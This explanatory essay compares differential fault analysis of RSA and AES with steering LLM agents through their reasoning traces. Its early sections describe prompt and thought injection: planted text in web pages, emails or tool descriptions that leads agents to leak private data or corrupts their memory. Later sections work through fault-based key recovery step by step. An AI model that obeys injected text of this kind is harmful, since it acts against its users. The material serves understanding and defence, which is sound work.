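# Differential fault analysis and the steering of LLM agents through their reasoning traces: how far the comparison holds

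## Two kinds of intermediate computation: cipher rounds and written reasoning

Differential fault analysis (DFA) is a technique for extracting a secret from a cryptographic device, such as the chip in a bank card. The attacker causes an error, called a fault, while the chip is computing, and compares the faulty output with the correct output for the same input. The difference between the two can be enough to work out the secret. Cryptographers published the first such attacks in the late 1990s.

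Language models now face an attack that looks similar. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model also controls an email account, a browser or a shell, that reasoning comes before an action, and text that gets into it can change the action. In both cases an attacker interferes with the middle of a computation and leaves the original request alone. Any further similarity depends largely on the intermediate steps, which are fixed arithmetic on numbers that never leave the chip in a cipher, and text, usually chosen partly at random, in a language model.

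### What a cipher keeps inside

A cipher is a procedure that uses a key to turn a readable message into an unreadable one and back again. The key is a string of bits that only the communicating parties should have. The procedure is usually public. For example, *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), published by the US government's standards institute, NIST, describes one of the most widely used ciphers in full, with worked examples. Secrecy therefore depends entirely on the key, which is 128 bits long in the smallest version of AES. That allows 2^128 possible keys, far too many to try one by one.

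A digital signature, by contrast, proves who issued a message and that nobody has altered it. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer produces the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the private key leaks, whoever has it can sign in the owner's name. If the key belonged to a certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of websites, an attacker could issue fake certificates that browsers would accept.

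AES copies a 128-bit block of the message into a four-by-four grid of bytes, which the standard calls the state and defines as the cipher's "intermediate result". It then transforms the grid in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the length of the key. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table, shifts the rows, mixes the columns (except in the last round) and combines the grid with a round key computed from the main key. The device outputs only the grid that remains after the last round.

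The earlier grids must stay secret because they can reveal the key. AES combines the state and round key by "exclusive or", which gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. Suppose four bits of the state are 1010 and the matching bits of the last round key are 0110. The output is then 1100. An outsider who sees only this output learns nothing about those four key bits, since any key bits could have produced it from some state. But if the outsider also knows that the state was 1010, applying the same operation to 1010 and 1100 gives 0110, the key bits. In the 128-bit version, the last round key is enough to compute the main key, so the intermediate state is about as sensitive as the key itself.

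*On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001) expands the paper that opened the field with an attack on a single faulty RSA signature. It models a cryptographic device as a black box containing keys that outsiders cannot reach. The attacker interacts with the box through its ordinary protocol and sees only its outputs. Occasionally, an error inside the box makes an output wrong. The error may come from an old bug, from heat or static electricity, or from an attacker who has physical possession of the device.

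Faults let an attacker learn about a cipher's intermediate state without observing it directly. One correct output reveals nothing useful about the state that produced it, but two outputs from the same input and key, differing only because of a fault at a certain step, limit what the state at that step can have been. The attacker has to assume something about the fault, such as that it flipped one bit, replaced one byte with a random value, or made the processor skip an instruction. These assumptions, along with those about where and when the fault strikes, make up a fault model. *SoK*, an introductory survey (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), divides the subject into fault modelling, which examines the methods of attack, and fault analysis, which examines the faulty results. The "analysis" in DFA is of the second kind, and it depends on the device computing the same thing in the same way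 each time.

### How a language model produces a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A program picks one token on the basis of those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. Then the longer text goes through the model again. For a prompt x and three new tokens, the probability of the whole sequence is

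P(t₁, t₂, t₃ | x) = P(t₁ | x) · P(t₂ | x, t₁) · P(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂),

so each token conditions everything after it.

In practice the model reuses earlier work at each step. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases. In the first, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and stores intermediate values for each token in a cache. In the second, it generates one token at a time and reuses the cache. This saves much computation, but the program could always rebuild the cache from the text. Everything an ordinary text model carries over from one token to the next follows from its fixed weights and the text so far. If someone changes a sentence in that text and the program recomputes the cache, the model has no separate record of the original sentence.

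The program commonly picks the token in one of two ways. In sampling, it draws at random, so a token with probability 0.4 is picked four times in ten. In greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token. An invented example shows how much the results can differ. A model has to process an invoice and first writes itself a three-token note. For simplicity, only two tokens are possible at each step.

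| Note so far | Likelier next token | Other next token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (nothing yet) | Check, 0.6 | Pay, 0.4 |
| Check | sender, 0.6 | amount, 0.4 |
| Check sender | first, 0.8 | later, 0.2 |
| Check amount | first, 0.7 | later, 0.3 |
| Pay | it, 0.9 | half, 0.1 |
| Pay it | now, 0.9 | later, 0.1 |
| Pay half | now, 0.6 | later, 0.4 |

Greedy decoding takes the middle column every time, so it writes "Check sender first". Under sampling, that note has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.288. The most common result under sampling is "Pay it now", with a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. Greedy decoding never produces it because it picks the most likely token at each step, and "Pay" is less likely than "Check" at the first.

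Now suppose somebody fixes the first token as "Pay" and lets the model write the rest, called a continuation. With greedy decoding, the continuation is always "it now". With sampling, it is "it now" 81% of the time. Changing one token has changed the probabilities of all the tokens that follow, though the invoice and the model are the same.

AES produces the same intermediate grids every time it runs on the same block with the same key, but two notes sampled from this toy model without interference match word for word only about 23% of the time. Real traces run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, with many more choices at each step, so two of them will hardly ever match. A difference between one disturbed run and one undisturbed run is therefore poor evidence that the disturbance had any effect.

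### Is the trace really the intermediate state?

Developers train some models to write at length before answering or acting. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model generates its tokens in the same way as any others, and special markers usually separate them from the final answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the rationale a model writes can misrepresent how it reached its answer. The model does a good deal of computation internally between one token and the next, and the trace need not include it. The trace therefore differs from a printout of the AES grid after each round, which would show the cipher's actual intermediate state. The program still always feeds the trace back to the model as input for later tokens, even though its accuracy as an account of the computation is often doubtful.

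A reasoning trace can be an input to the model's decision without having much influence on it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers altered reasoning traces and tracked an internal signal related to safety. In hard cases, the alteration left lasting changes in that signal, often well past the altered step, which suggests that the model was using the changed reasoning in its decision. In easy cases, the model acknowledged the inserted step and soon returned to its original position. The paper's interpretation is that the trace is part of the computation in hard cases and closer to a rationalisation in easy ones. In AES, by contrast, a changed bit in the state always goes into the next operation like any other bit, and the cipher has no separate source for the right answer.

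The two also differ in how well they are hidden, though less than one might think. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are available for download) can read and edit the trace freely, while some commercial providers encrypt it before it leaves their servers. The cryptography blog post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* describes a weekend of experimenting with encrypted traces, which turned up no very exciting weakness. An August 2026 update adds that a group of European researchers had since turned the idea into a working attack.

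### The agent loop, and text from outside

An LLM agent is a language model that acts through tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds to this definition that an agent keeps information from one turn to the next and pursues a goal through a sequence of actions. For example, a user might ask an agent to move a dentist's appointment to next week. The model writes a short trace saying that it needs to see the calendar. It then writes a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that names the calendar tool and the dates. Ordinary software outside the model recognises the call, runs it and adds the result to the text. The model reads the result, reasons about which day is free and calls the email tool to write to the dentist. It receives another result and continues in this way until it writes a closing message to the user.

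*AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents, supports two variants of this loop. In one, the model alternates between written reasoning and actions; in the other, it uses its built-in tool-calling format. In both, the tool's result passes through the workbench before it reaches the agent, and the workbench can record the result or replace it with a faulty one. Someone who intercepts results at that point can disturb the run without editing the model or its trace.

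An outsider may not even need that position, because tool results include web pages, incoming emails and shared documents, whose writers decide what they contain. Prompt injection means placing instructions in such material so that the agent acts against its user's wishes. It works when the model fails to distinguish what its user wants from what it is reading, since both arrive as tokens in the same text. In one of Chu's examples, a document found in a routine web search corrupts an agent's long-term memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later. In another, instructions in the description of a connected tool lead the agent to send out private data. Planted text can stay in place until an agent reads it, whereas a pulse aimed at a chip lasts on the order of a nanosecond.

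If the model tends to trust the earlier reasoning in its trace, outside text may have more influence when it looks like that reasoning. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) calls this thought injection. It is a form of prompt injection and arrives by the same routes as other forms.

### Learning a secret and making a system act

An attack, as the word is used here, can aim to learn a secret, such as a key, or to make a system do something it should not do. Fault attacks on hardware are used for both. Liu and colleagues list key extraction alongside bypassing secure boot, which checks that a device starts only approved software. Horvath and colleagues likewise list both inferring secret data and bypassing authentication checks.

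DFA has only the first aim. A faulty signature fails verification, so it is useful to the attacker only for what it reveals about the private key, and extracting that information takes a calculation after the device has finished. Steering an agent has the second aim. The disturbed output, such as a sent email or a copied file, is already what the attacker wanted, and there may be nothing left to calculate. In this respect, a glitch that bypasses a startup check is probably the closest hardware attack to steering.

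Steering can also expose a secret, as when an attacker gets an agent to send out a password. But the agent then discloses the password directly, whereas an attacker using DFA infers the secret from faulty outputs. Researchers who insert errors into reasoning traces to see whether models recover are closer to DFA in one respect, since they also disturb a computation to learn something. However, they are studying how the model responds to errors rather than trying to recover a secret.

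As of December 2026, no published work appears to compare reasoning traces with DFA explicitly. The comparison is an analogy, so a result about ciphers proves nothing about agents. The shared term "fault injection" can hide this. Papers on agents often use it, but *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between cooperating agents, traces it to dependability testing, in which engineers cause errors on purpose to find out whether a system can cope with them. The practice began with simulated faults in processors and memory, moved on to networked software, and has now reached agents, where one tool modifies the language model's responses. Dependability testing looks for weaknesses in order to repair them, whereas DFA uses faults to recover a secret key.

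### Five questions to ask of each attack

An analogy like this is useful only if readers can see where it fails. Asking the same five questions about attacks on hardware and attacks on models helps to show where it does.

1. What does the attacker disturb? It may be a bit in a register, a whole round of a cipher, a sentence in a trace, or a document that the agent will read before it writes its next trace. Only some of these are intermediate states in the strict sense. A planted document is an input, even if it arrives halfway through.

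2. Who can reach it? Most faults in hardware require the attacker to have the device at hand, together with some equipment. Liu and colleagues estimate the cost at about $50 for the cheapest voltage or clock glitching and over $50,000 for the most expensive laser set-ups. To edit a trace directly, one needs control of the software that runs the model. To plant text in a web page, one needs a web page.

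3. How does the attacker choose the point? A cipher has numbered rounds that come in the same order every time, so "the ninth round" means the same thing in every run. The ninth sentence of a sampled trace may have no counterpart in the next one. Some experimenters settle for fixed positions all the same, and one attack on agents sidesteps the problem by optimising its text against an edited trace.

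4. What does the attacker compare the result with? DFA in its basic form needs a correct and faulty pair, two outputs from the same input and key. For a model the comparison might be with an undisturbed run, with many such runs, or with a known right answer. An attacker who only wants an email sent can look to see whether it went.

5. What does the attacker gain? A recovered key lets its new owner decrypt or sign at will until someone replaces it, with no further faults. A steered agent performs an action, and to get another the attacker generally has to steer it again, unless the planted text has found its way into the agent's memory.

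## A single faulty RSA signature

In September 1996 the American telecommunications research company Bellcore announced that a smart card's errors could reveal its private key. The press release, *Now, Smart Cards Can Leak Secrets* (Bellcore, 1996), credits Richard Lipton with the crucial observation. Lipton worked out the attacks with Dan Boneh and Richard DeMillo, and the three presented them the following spring in *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 1997), where the most damaging attack needs one faulty signature.

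The Bellcore team had not carried out its attacks, and the 2001 version of the paper still describes them as theoretical. Some in the field also doubted that the idea was new. Kocher (1996), in *Fault-induced crypto attacks and the RISKS of press releases*, objected that cryptographers had discussed such attacks for years and that criminals had already carried them out. The team's new contribution was probably the mathematics, which showed how little an attacker needs.

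### Signing in two halves

RSA is a widely used system for signatures and encryption. The owner of a key picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product N together with a number e, the public exponent. The owner keeps p, q and a private exponent d secret. To sign a message x, which for this purpose is a number smaller than N, the owner computes

S = x^d mod N,

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Anyone can check the signature by computing S^e mod N, which gives back x if the signature is right. In practice x is a short digest of the real message, padded to the length of N. Anybody who could split N into p and q could compute d, but N is typically 2,048 bits long, and there is no known practical way to factor a well-chosen number of that size on today's computers.

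Raising a number to a power as large as d is slow. A device that stores p and q can save time by computing x^d mod p and x^d mod q separately and then combining the results. By the Chinese remainder theorem, exactly one number from 0 to N − 1 leaves those two remainders, and that number is S. Each of the two calculations uses numbers half as long, so a multiplication takes about a quarter of the time. The exponent is also half as long, which halves the number of multiplications, so each calculation takes about an eighth as long as the full one. Combining the results takes almost no time. Nearly all RSA software signs this way because it is about four times as fast.

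Take p = 11 and q = 13, so N = 143, with e = 7 and d = 103. The message is 9.

- The half modulo 11 is 9^103 mod 11 = 3.
- The half modulo 13 is 9^103 mod 13 = 9.
- The device joins them as 78 × 3 + 66 × 9 = 828, and 828 mod 143 = 113.

The constants 78 and 66 depend only on the primes. 78 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11 and 0 when divided by 13, while 66 leaves 0 and 1 respectively. The signature is 113, which passes the check because 113^7 mod 143 = 9.

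### What one wrong half gives away

Suppose a fault makes the half modulo 13 come out as 10 instead of 9. The device then computes 78 × 3 + 66 × 10 = 894 and outputs 894 mod 143 = 36.

An attacker who has both signatures subtracts one from the other and gets 113 − 36 = 77. The half modulo 11 was right both times, so both signatures leave the same remainder when divided by 11, and their difference is a multiple of 11. It isn't a multiple of 13, because the halves modulo 13 differ. The greatest common divisor of 77 and 143 is therefore 11, one of the secret primes. Dividing 143 by 11 gives the other. The attacker can then compute d = 103, since 7 × 103 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (11 − 1) × (13 − 1) = 120.

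For a fault in the half modulo q, writing S′ for the faulty signature, the rule is

gcd(S − S′, N) = p,

and a fault in the half modulo p gives q instead. Rauzy and Guilley (2014), in *A Formal Proof of Countermeasures Against Fault Injection Attacks on CRT-RSA*, start their proof from the fact that the greatest common divisor of N and any other number can only be 1, p, q or N. Factoring N directly is hopeless, but finding a greatest common divisor is easy. Euclid's ancient method does it in moments even for numbers hundreds of digits long, which is why longer keys are no protection against this attack.

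The attack requires very little control over the fault. In the example, any of the twelve wrong values for the half modulo 13 would have exposed the factor 11. The fault can flip one bit or scramble a whole register, and there can be any number of errors, as long as they all fall in the same half. Timing hardly matters either. The two exponentiations take up nearly all of the signing time, so a brief disturbance at a random moment will most likely hit one of them, whereas attacks on AES depend on hitting the right round.

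The attack fails if both halves are wrong. If the half modulo 11 had come out as 4 and the half modulo 13 as 10, the signature would have been 114. Subtracting 114 from 113 gives −1, which has no factor in common with 143 other than 1.

### Doing without the correct signature

To get a correct and faulty pair, the attacker has to see the device sign the same message twice. A few days after Bellcore's announcement, Lenstra (1996), in *Memo on RSA signature generation in the presence of faults*, removed that requirement. The attacker raises the faulty signature to the public exponent e, as anyone checking it would. The result agrees with the message modulo the prime whose half was right, and disagrees modulo the other. For a fault in the half modulo q, this gives

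gcd(x − S′^e, N) = p.

With the numbers above, 36^7 mod 143 = 75. The message was 9, and 9 − 75 = −66. The greatest common divisor of 66 and 143 is again 11.

The attacker can use the message in place of the correct signature because the public key turns any correct signature back into the message. The attacker therefore compares against a known right answer instead of a second run. This requires knowing exactly what the device signed, including the padding, so random padding that outsiders can't predict hinders the attack.

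### Schemes that take more faults

The same attack works on Rabin signatures, which are related to RSA signatures, when the device computes them in two halves. Attacks on the other schemes that the 2001 paper examines in detail need more faults. Boneh and colleagues give the following rough figures for key sizes that were standard at the time.

| Scheme | Fault | Faulty runs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
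| RSA signature computed in two halves | Any error confined to one half | 1 |
| Fiat–Shamir identification | One flipped bit in a stored random number | About 10 |
| RSA signature computed in one piece | One flipped bit at a random step | About 1,000 |
| Schnorr identification | One flipped bit in a stored random number | About 10,000 |

When a device computes an RSA signature without splitting the calculation, it works through the secret exponent d bit by bit and updates a running product. A flipped bit in that product changes the signature in a way that depends on the bits of d not yet processed. The attacker guesses a few bits of d at a time and checks whether that guess and a single flipped bit would produce one of the faulty signatures. This works only if the faults lie close enough together for the attacker to guess the bits between them, so the attack needs many faulty signatures.

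Fiat–Shamir and Schnorr are protocols in which a card proves that it knows a secret without revealing it. The card picks a random number, sends a value computed from it, waits for a challenge, and answers using both the random number and the secret. Because the attacker sends the challenge, the card waits for as long as the attacker needs to flip a bit. In Fiat–Shamir, the attacker can try all the possible flips because there are so few, work out the random number and remove it from the answer. In Schnorr, each fault reveals only one bit of one random number, so the attacker has to keep causing faults until they have hit every bit position.

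### Faults that nobody caused

Lipton warned in 1996 that even physically secured servers were at risk, since every computer makes an occasional error. Nobody looked for such errors across the internet until almost two decades later, when Weimer (2015), in *Factoring RSA Keys With TLS Perfect Forward Secrecy*, searched for them in TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. At the start of many TLS connections, the server signs some fresh data to prove its identity. In versions up to 1.2, the server sends that signature and everything it covers across the network unencrypted, and Lenstra's variant requires only these.

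Many programmers believed at the time that only smart cards needed protection against the attack. Over several months, Weimer's crawler made nearly five billion relevant connections and recovered more than 270 private keys, most of them from one manufacturer's network equipment. One device had apparently stored a corrupted key, so every signature it produced revealed the key. Another manufacturer, ZyXEL, had fixed the underlying bug two years earlier but had treated it as an ordinary malfunction unrelated to security.

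Sullivan, Sippe and colleagues (2022), in *Open to a fault*, showed that an attacker need not connect to the server. They recorded the opening messages of 5.8 billion TLS connections passing through two university networks, which included 2.7 billion server signatures. Nearly 2,000 of the signatures were invalid, but most of these were useless for the attack. In 1,442 cases, for instance, the RSA arithmetic had evidently worked, but the signature was for different data than expected. Eleven signatures, about one in 250 million, revealed a prime factor of the server's RSA modulus.

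Those eleven signatures exposed three private keys belonging to the Chinese internet company Baidu, which had used them to secure more than a million of the recorded connections. Nine came from the same key and revealed the same prime, so the error must always have occurred in the same half of the computation. Sullivan and colleagues suspect a single failing piece of hardware. They also recovered 127 keys, mostly from network devices, by examining old internet scans and running new ones.

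Eavesdroppers can carry out the attack on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. This had seemed infeasible because the signed data include a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. But the secret affects only the digest, which is a small part of the padded number. *Passive SSH Key Compromise via Lattices* (Ryan, He and colleagues, 2023) uses a more elaborate method that works even when a part of this size is unknown. The researchers found more than 590,000 invalid RSA signatures among about 5.2 billion SSH records and obtained 189 private keys from them.

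The people who recovered these keys did not cause the faults, so they could not choose a device, a moment or an injection point. They could rely on whatever errors occurred only because the attack works with almost any error in one half of the signing computation. An eavesdropper with a recovered key can impersonate the server and decrypt previously recorded traffic from TLS connections that used an older key-exchange method. Neither leaves a trace on the server.

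### Checking before release

The simplest defence is for the device to verify each signature before sending it. In the example, it would compute 36^7 mod 143, get 75 instead of 9, and withhold the faulty signature that the attacker needs for the calculation.

This check takes little computation because the public exponent is usually small. The most common choice is 65,537, or 2^16 + 1, which requires sixteen squarings and one multiplication. Signing with a 2,048-bit key takes about a thousand squarings in each half, though on shorter numbers. Weimer cites a cryptographic library developer's estimate that a setting that includes this check causes a slowdown of up to 10%. Bellcore's release had suggested doing the whole computation twice and comparing the answers, which doubles the time. Repetition would also miss a corrupted stored key, since both runs would produce the same wrong signature,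 but a check against the intact public key would catch it.

OpenSSL, a widely used library, has had a check since 2001, but most of the others that Sullivan and colleagues reviewed added one only in 2015. Baidu also fixed its problem by adding a check in software. When a check fails, the NSS library reports an error, which Weimer considers the best response. OpenSSL instead computes the signature again in one piece and releases the second result unchecked. A fault in that second computation would be much less useful to an attacker, who would need thousands of faulty signatures.

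Rauzy and Guilley list three objections to the check. Some devices don't store e, a large e makes checking as slow as signing, and an attacker who can cause faults at will may target the comparison. The cryptographer Adi Shamir proposed a test that needs less computation, in which the device includes a small extra factor in both halves and checks at the end that their results agree modulo that factor. This test does not cover the joining step, and Rauzy and Guilley found many single faults that defeat it. They proved that a more elaborate version by Aumüller and colleagues withstands any single fault in their model.

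Checking the output does not help in Fiat–Shamir, because the card computes its answer correctly from a stored number that the fault has already changed. Boneh and colleagues recommend protecting the memory with error-detecting bits instead.

The RSA check is also exact, because only one number below N is a valid signature for a given key and padded message. In the example, 113 passes and the other 142 numbers fail, including those that differ from 113 by a single bit. The device can reject a faulty signature without determining how serious the error is or what caused it. A reasoning trace cannot be checked this way, because many differently worded traces can lead to the right action.

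## Choosing the round in AES

The attack on RSA signatures uses a faulty signature to help factor the public number N. Secret-key ciphers, in which both parties hold the same key, have no such number, so early reports of Bellcore's discovery stressed that the attack did not apply to them. In October 1996, Shamir (1996) announced in *A new attack on DES* that he and Eli Biham had extended it to almost all secret-key ciphers. They had tested it on DES, then the US government's encryption standard, and a PC had found the key from fewer than 200 ciphertexts, or encrypted messages.

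Biham and Shamir (1997) named the technique in *Differential Fault Analysis of Secret Key Cryptosystems*. *Improved Differential Fault Analysis*, Anderson and Kuhn's response to the announcement, describes an attack on DES that needs fewer than ten ciphertexts and relies on a kind of fault already used against real smart cards.

The timing of the fault matters a great deal in attacks on ciphers, though hardly at all in the RSA attack. The 128-bit version of AES has ten rounds. One randomly altered byte at the start of round 8 can be enough to find the key, while the same fault at the start of round 10 reveals nothing.

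### How a pair of outputs rules out keys

Inducing a fault is only part of the attack, as Nagpal (2024) notes in slides for a course at Graz University of Technology. The attacker must also compare the correct and faulty computations. To do this, the attacker picks an intermediate value that the cipher combines with only a small part of the last round key, so there are few guesses to try for that part. For each guess, the attacker undoes the last steps on both the correct and the faulty output. If the two intermediate values differ in a way that the fault could not have caused, the guess is wrong.

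For example, suppose the last step of a cipher looks up a four-bit number in the table below and combines the result with a four-bit key by exclusive or. The table comes from Lilliput, a cipher for small devices.

| Input | Result | Input | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 15 |
| 4 | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 14 | 13 |
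| 7 | 14 | 15 | 12 |

The key is 6 and the table's input is 5. The table gives 3, and combining 3 with 6 gives an output of 5. A fault then flips the last bit of the input, changing it from 5 to 4. The table now gives 9, and the output is 15.

The attacker sees the outputs 5 and 15 and knows that the fault flips the last bit, but doesn't know the input or the key. Combining the two outputs by exclusive or gives 10. The key cancels out because it went into both, so 10 is also the difference between the two table results. Eight pairs of inputs differ only in the last bit, and of these only 4 and 5 have results that differ by 10. The key is therefore 6 if the correct input was 5, or 12 if it was 4, which rules out the other fourteen keys.

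A second fault identifies the key. If it flips the next bit, the input becomes 7 and the output 8. The same reasoning leaves 6 and 11 as possible keys, and only 6 was also possible after the first fault.

### Following one wrong byte

An attacker usually can't flip a chosen bit in AES. A more realistic fault replaces one byte of the state with a random value, so the attacker doesn't know the difference it causes. The cipher's structure makes up for much of this missing information because of how each of the four steps in a round affects the difference between the correct and the faulty state.

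- Byte substitution turns a nonzero difference into another nonzero difference, which depends on the secret value of the byte. Bytes that agree in both runs still agree afterwards.
- The row shift moves bytes sideways within their rows, and any differences move with them.
- Column mixing computes each new byte of a column from all four old ones. A difference in one byte spreads to the whole column in fixed proportions.
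- Key addition leaves every difference as it was, because both runs use the same key.

The mixing step is especially helpful to the attacker because it multiplies a one-byte difference by numbers that do not depend on the key or the message. If the top byte of a column differs by 5 and the other three agree, the four bytes differ by 10, 5, 5 and 15 after mixing, which is 2, 1, 1 and 3 times the original difference. (AES has its own rules for multiplying bytes, but ordinary arithmetic gives the same results here.) A difference in another row produces the same multiples in a different order.

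Now suppose a fault changes one byte at the start of round 8. Byte substitution turns the difference into another unknown value, and column mixing spreads it to all four bytes of one column. In round 9, substitution changes each of these four differences. The row shift then moves them into four different columns, and mixing spreads each one through its column, so all sixteen bytes differ. The attacker doesn't know any of these differences, but the four in each column are fixed multiples of one unknown number.

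Round 10 has no column mixing, so each output byte depends on only one byte of the state before that round and one byte of the last round key.

### From one fault to 256 keys

The attacker can now treat the four columns separately. Each involves four bytes of the last round key, which have 2^32 possible values, or about 4.3 billion. Derbez, Fouque and Leresteux (2011), in *Meet-in-the-Middle and Impossible Differential Fault Analysis on AES*, write the differences in one such column as X, X, 3X and 2X, where X is unknown, and count the solutions. There are about 2^8 possible values of X, so there are 2^40 combinations of X and the four key bytes. Each of the four equations holds by chance about once in 2^8, so all four together hold about once in 2^32. That leaves

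2^40 / 2^32 = 2^8

possibilities for the four key bytes, or about 256. Repeating this for the other columns gives 2^8 possibilities for each, and 2^32 for the whole round key.

An ordinary computer can try that many keys. Mukhopadhyay (2009) reported this result for one pair of correct and faulty ciphertexts in *An Improved Fault Based Attack of the Advanced Encryption Standard*. In simulations, a second pair determined the key without any search.

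A second step, published in 2011, reduces the 2^32 candidates from a single pair to about 2^8. It works because the differences also had fixed proportions one round earlier, when the fault had reached only one column. Since the last round key determines all the others, the attacker can use each candidate to undo two rounds and check the four differences at the end of round 8. The first difference and the proportions determine the other three. A wrong key matches all three by chance about once in 2^24 tries, so about 2^32 / 2^24 = 2^8 candidates remain.

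These figures assume that the attacker knows which byte the fault changed. Trying all sixteen positions gives at most sixteen times as many candidates, about 4,000. If the attacker knows the message, they can find the right key by encrypting the message with each candidate.

### Too late or too early

Attacks on other rounds need more faults. The table compares published attacks on the 128-bit version by where the fault strikes.

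| Fault at the start of | Output bytes that change | Faulty outputs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Round 10 | 1 | About 50, with one-bit flips |
| Round 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Round 8 | 16 | 2, or 1 with a search |
| Round 7 | 16 | 5 to 1,000, with a long search |

A random byte fault at the start of round 10 reveals nothing about the key, because undoing the round with any value of the key byte gives a difference that the fault could have caused. A one-bit flip can cause only eight differences, so it rules out some values, but it affects only one byte of the output and therefore reveals information about only one byte of the key. The figure of 50 for such an attack comes from a comparison in *A Differential Fault Attack Technique against SPN Structures* (Piret and Quisquater, 2003).

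Piret and Quisquater also found the attacks on rounds 9 and 8. A fault at the start of round 9 goes through column mixing only once, so it changes four bytes of the output and involves four bytes of the key. Two such faults usually determine those four bytes, so recovering the whole key takes eight faults. A fault at the start of round 8 replaces four round-9 faults, because it produces one difference in every column before the mixing in round 9. In simulations, two round-8 faults never left more than 16 possible keys, and in 77% of cases they left only one. The calculation took a few seconds. Earlier attacks that used random byte faults had needed about 40 or 250 faulty outputs.

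A fault one round earlier, at the start of round 7, is harder to exploit. It spreads to all sixteen bytes by the end of round 8. Round 9 then mixes four separately altered differences in each column, which destroys the simple proportions that the attacker would check just before round 10. The proportions still hold at the end of round 8, but the attacker must undo two rounds to check them there. Derbez and his co-authors calculate that each byte of the state at that point depends on five unknown bytes derived from the key, instead of one.

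They nevertheless found two ways to attack round 7. One searches for keys that restore the proportions at the end of round 8. It can work with five faults if they all change the same byte, but a program for it took about 13 days on a desktop processor of the time.

The other relies on the weaker fact that no byte can have a difference of zero just before the column mixing in round 9. Any choice of four key bytes that implies such a zero is wrong, but a pair from round 7 rules out only about one in 64 of the possible choices, whereas a pair from round 8 leaves only about one in 16 million. The method therefore needs roughly 1,000 pairs. If all the faults change the same byte during encryptions of the same message, 45 faulty outputs are enough, because any two of them can serve as a pair. The researchers tested the method on a microprocessor board by disturbing its clock.

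An attacker might still prefer round 7 because it may be unprotected. A common defence is to compute a round twice and compare the results, which takes extra time or chip area. According to Derbez and colleagues, designers used to protect only the first three and last three rounds, which left round 7 exposed. They conclude that the 128-bit version needs protection in every round.

How early a fault can occur and still be useful also depends on the method. Hemme attacked the early rounds of DES by using faults to force collisions, in which different computations give the same result. One-bit errors in the second and third rounds were enough to extract the first round key from a real smart card within a few hours.

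### When the attacker doesn't know where the fault struck

The same trade-off appears in a recent attack on Lilliput, the cipher whose table appears in the example above. Lilliput divides its state into sixteen four-bit pieces and has 30 rounds, numbered from 0 to 29. In *Differential Fault Analysis of LILLIPUT under Random-Location Nibble Faults*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker can choose the round but not the piece, and isn't told which piece the fault changed. The attacker must first work that out from the differences in the output.

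The researchers considered faults in rounds 26, 27 and 28, and chose round 27. A fault in round 26 has more time to spread, so it is difficult to tell from the output where it began. A fault in round 28 is easier to locate, but it passes through too few table lookups that involve the key. A fault in round 27 can still be located from the output, and it reaches enough of the last two round keys.

In simulations, the rule for locating the fault was right 99.998% of the time. The attack recovered the targeted parts of the round keys in 91% of trials with 32 faulty outputs and in 99% with 46. A short search then finds the rest of the key. Eight of the 32,768 trials failed even with 1,000 faults, because an error in locating a fault had removed the correct key from the list of candidates.

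Xie and colleagues did not test the attack on a device, and they acknowledge that hitting a particular round may be difficult. But an attacker who cannot reliably hit the intended round can sometimes sort the outputs afterwards. In AES, a random byte fault at the start of round 9 changes only four bytes of the output, so an attacker who wants such faults can discard outputs with any other pattern. Faults in rounds 7 and 8 are harder to tell apart because both change all sixteen bytes. Piret and Quisquater found that combining a good pair from round 8 with one from an earlier fault left no possible key, so the attacker can tell that something is wrong. They estimate that if only one pair in a hundred is good, the attacker has to examine about 10,000 combinations of two pairs, which is feasible because each test is quick.

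### Choosing a bit by calculation

An attacker with more precise equipment, such as a laser, may be able to flip a particular bit, and must then choose which bit of the state to flip as well as which round to target. In *MIFA*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) use optimisation software to make this choice for DEFAULT, a 128-bit cipher designed to resist DFA.

The Lilliput example worked because only one pair of inputs produced the observed difference. DEFAULT's defence is the substitution table used in part of the cipher. For certain input differences, this table gives the same output difference whatever the secret value is, so a pair of outputs with such a difference rules out no secret values. The designers argued that at least 2^64 keys would always remain, however many faults the attacker caused. Other cryptographers refuted this in 2022, and a 2024 attack on the simpler version of the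 cipher, which uses the same key in every round, found the key with five faults in the fifth-to-last round.

Shin and colleagues needed only two faults for this version, in the seventh- or eighth-to-last round. They describe every way a difference can spread through those rounds as linear inequalities whose variables are 0 or 1, which existing software for mixed-integer linear programming can solve. The attacker enters the flipped bit and the difference between the two outputs, and the software searches for paths that connect them. If there is exactly one, the attacker knows the difference at every step in between and can test possible keys against all these differences. If there are several, the attacker causes another fault and tries again.

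The researchers then compared all 128 single-bit faults. A useful fault should lead to many differences that can rule out keys. But a fault that spreads quickly has more possible routes to the output, so it is less likely to have only one.

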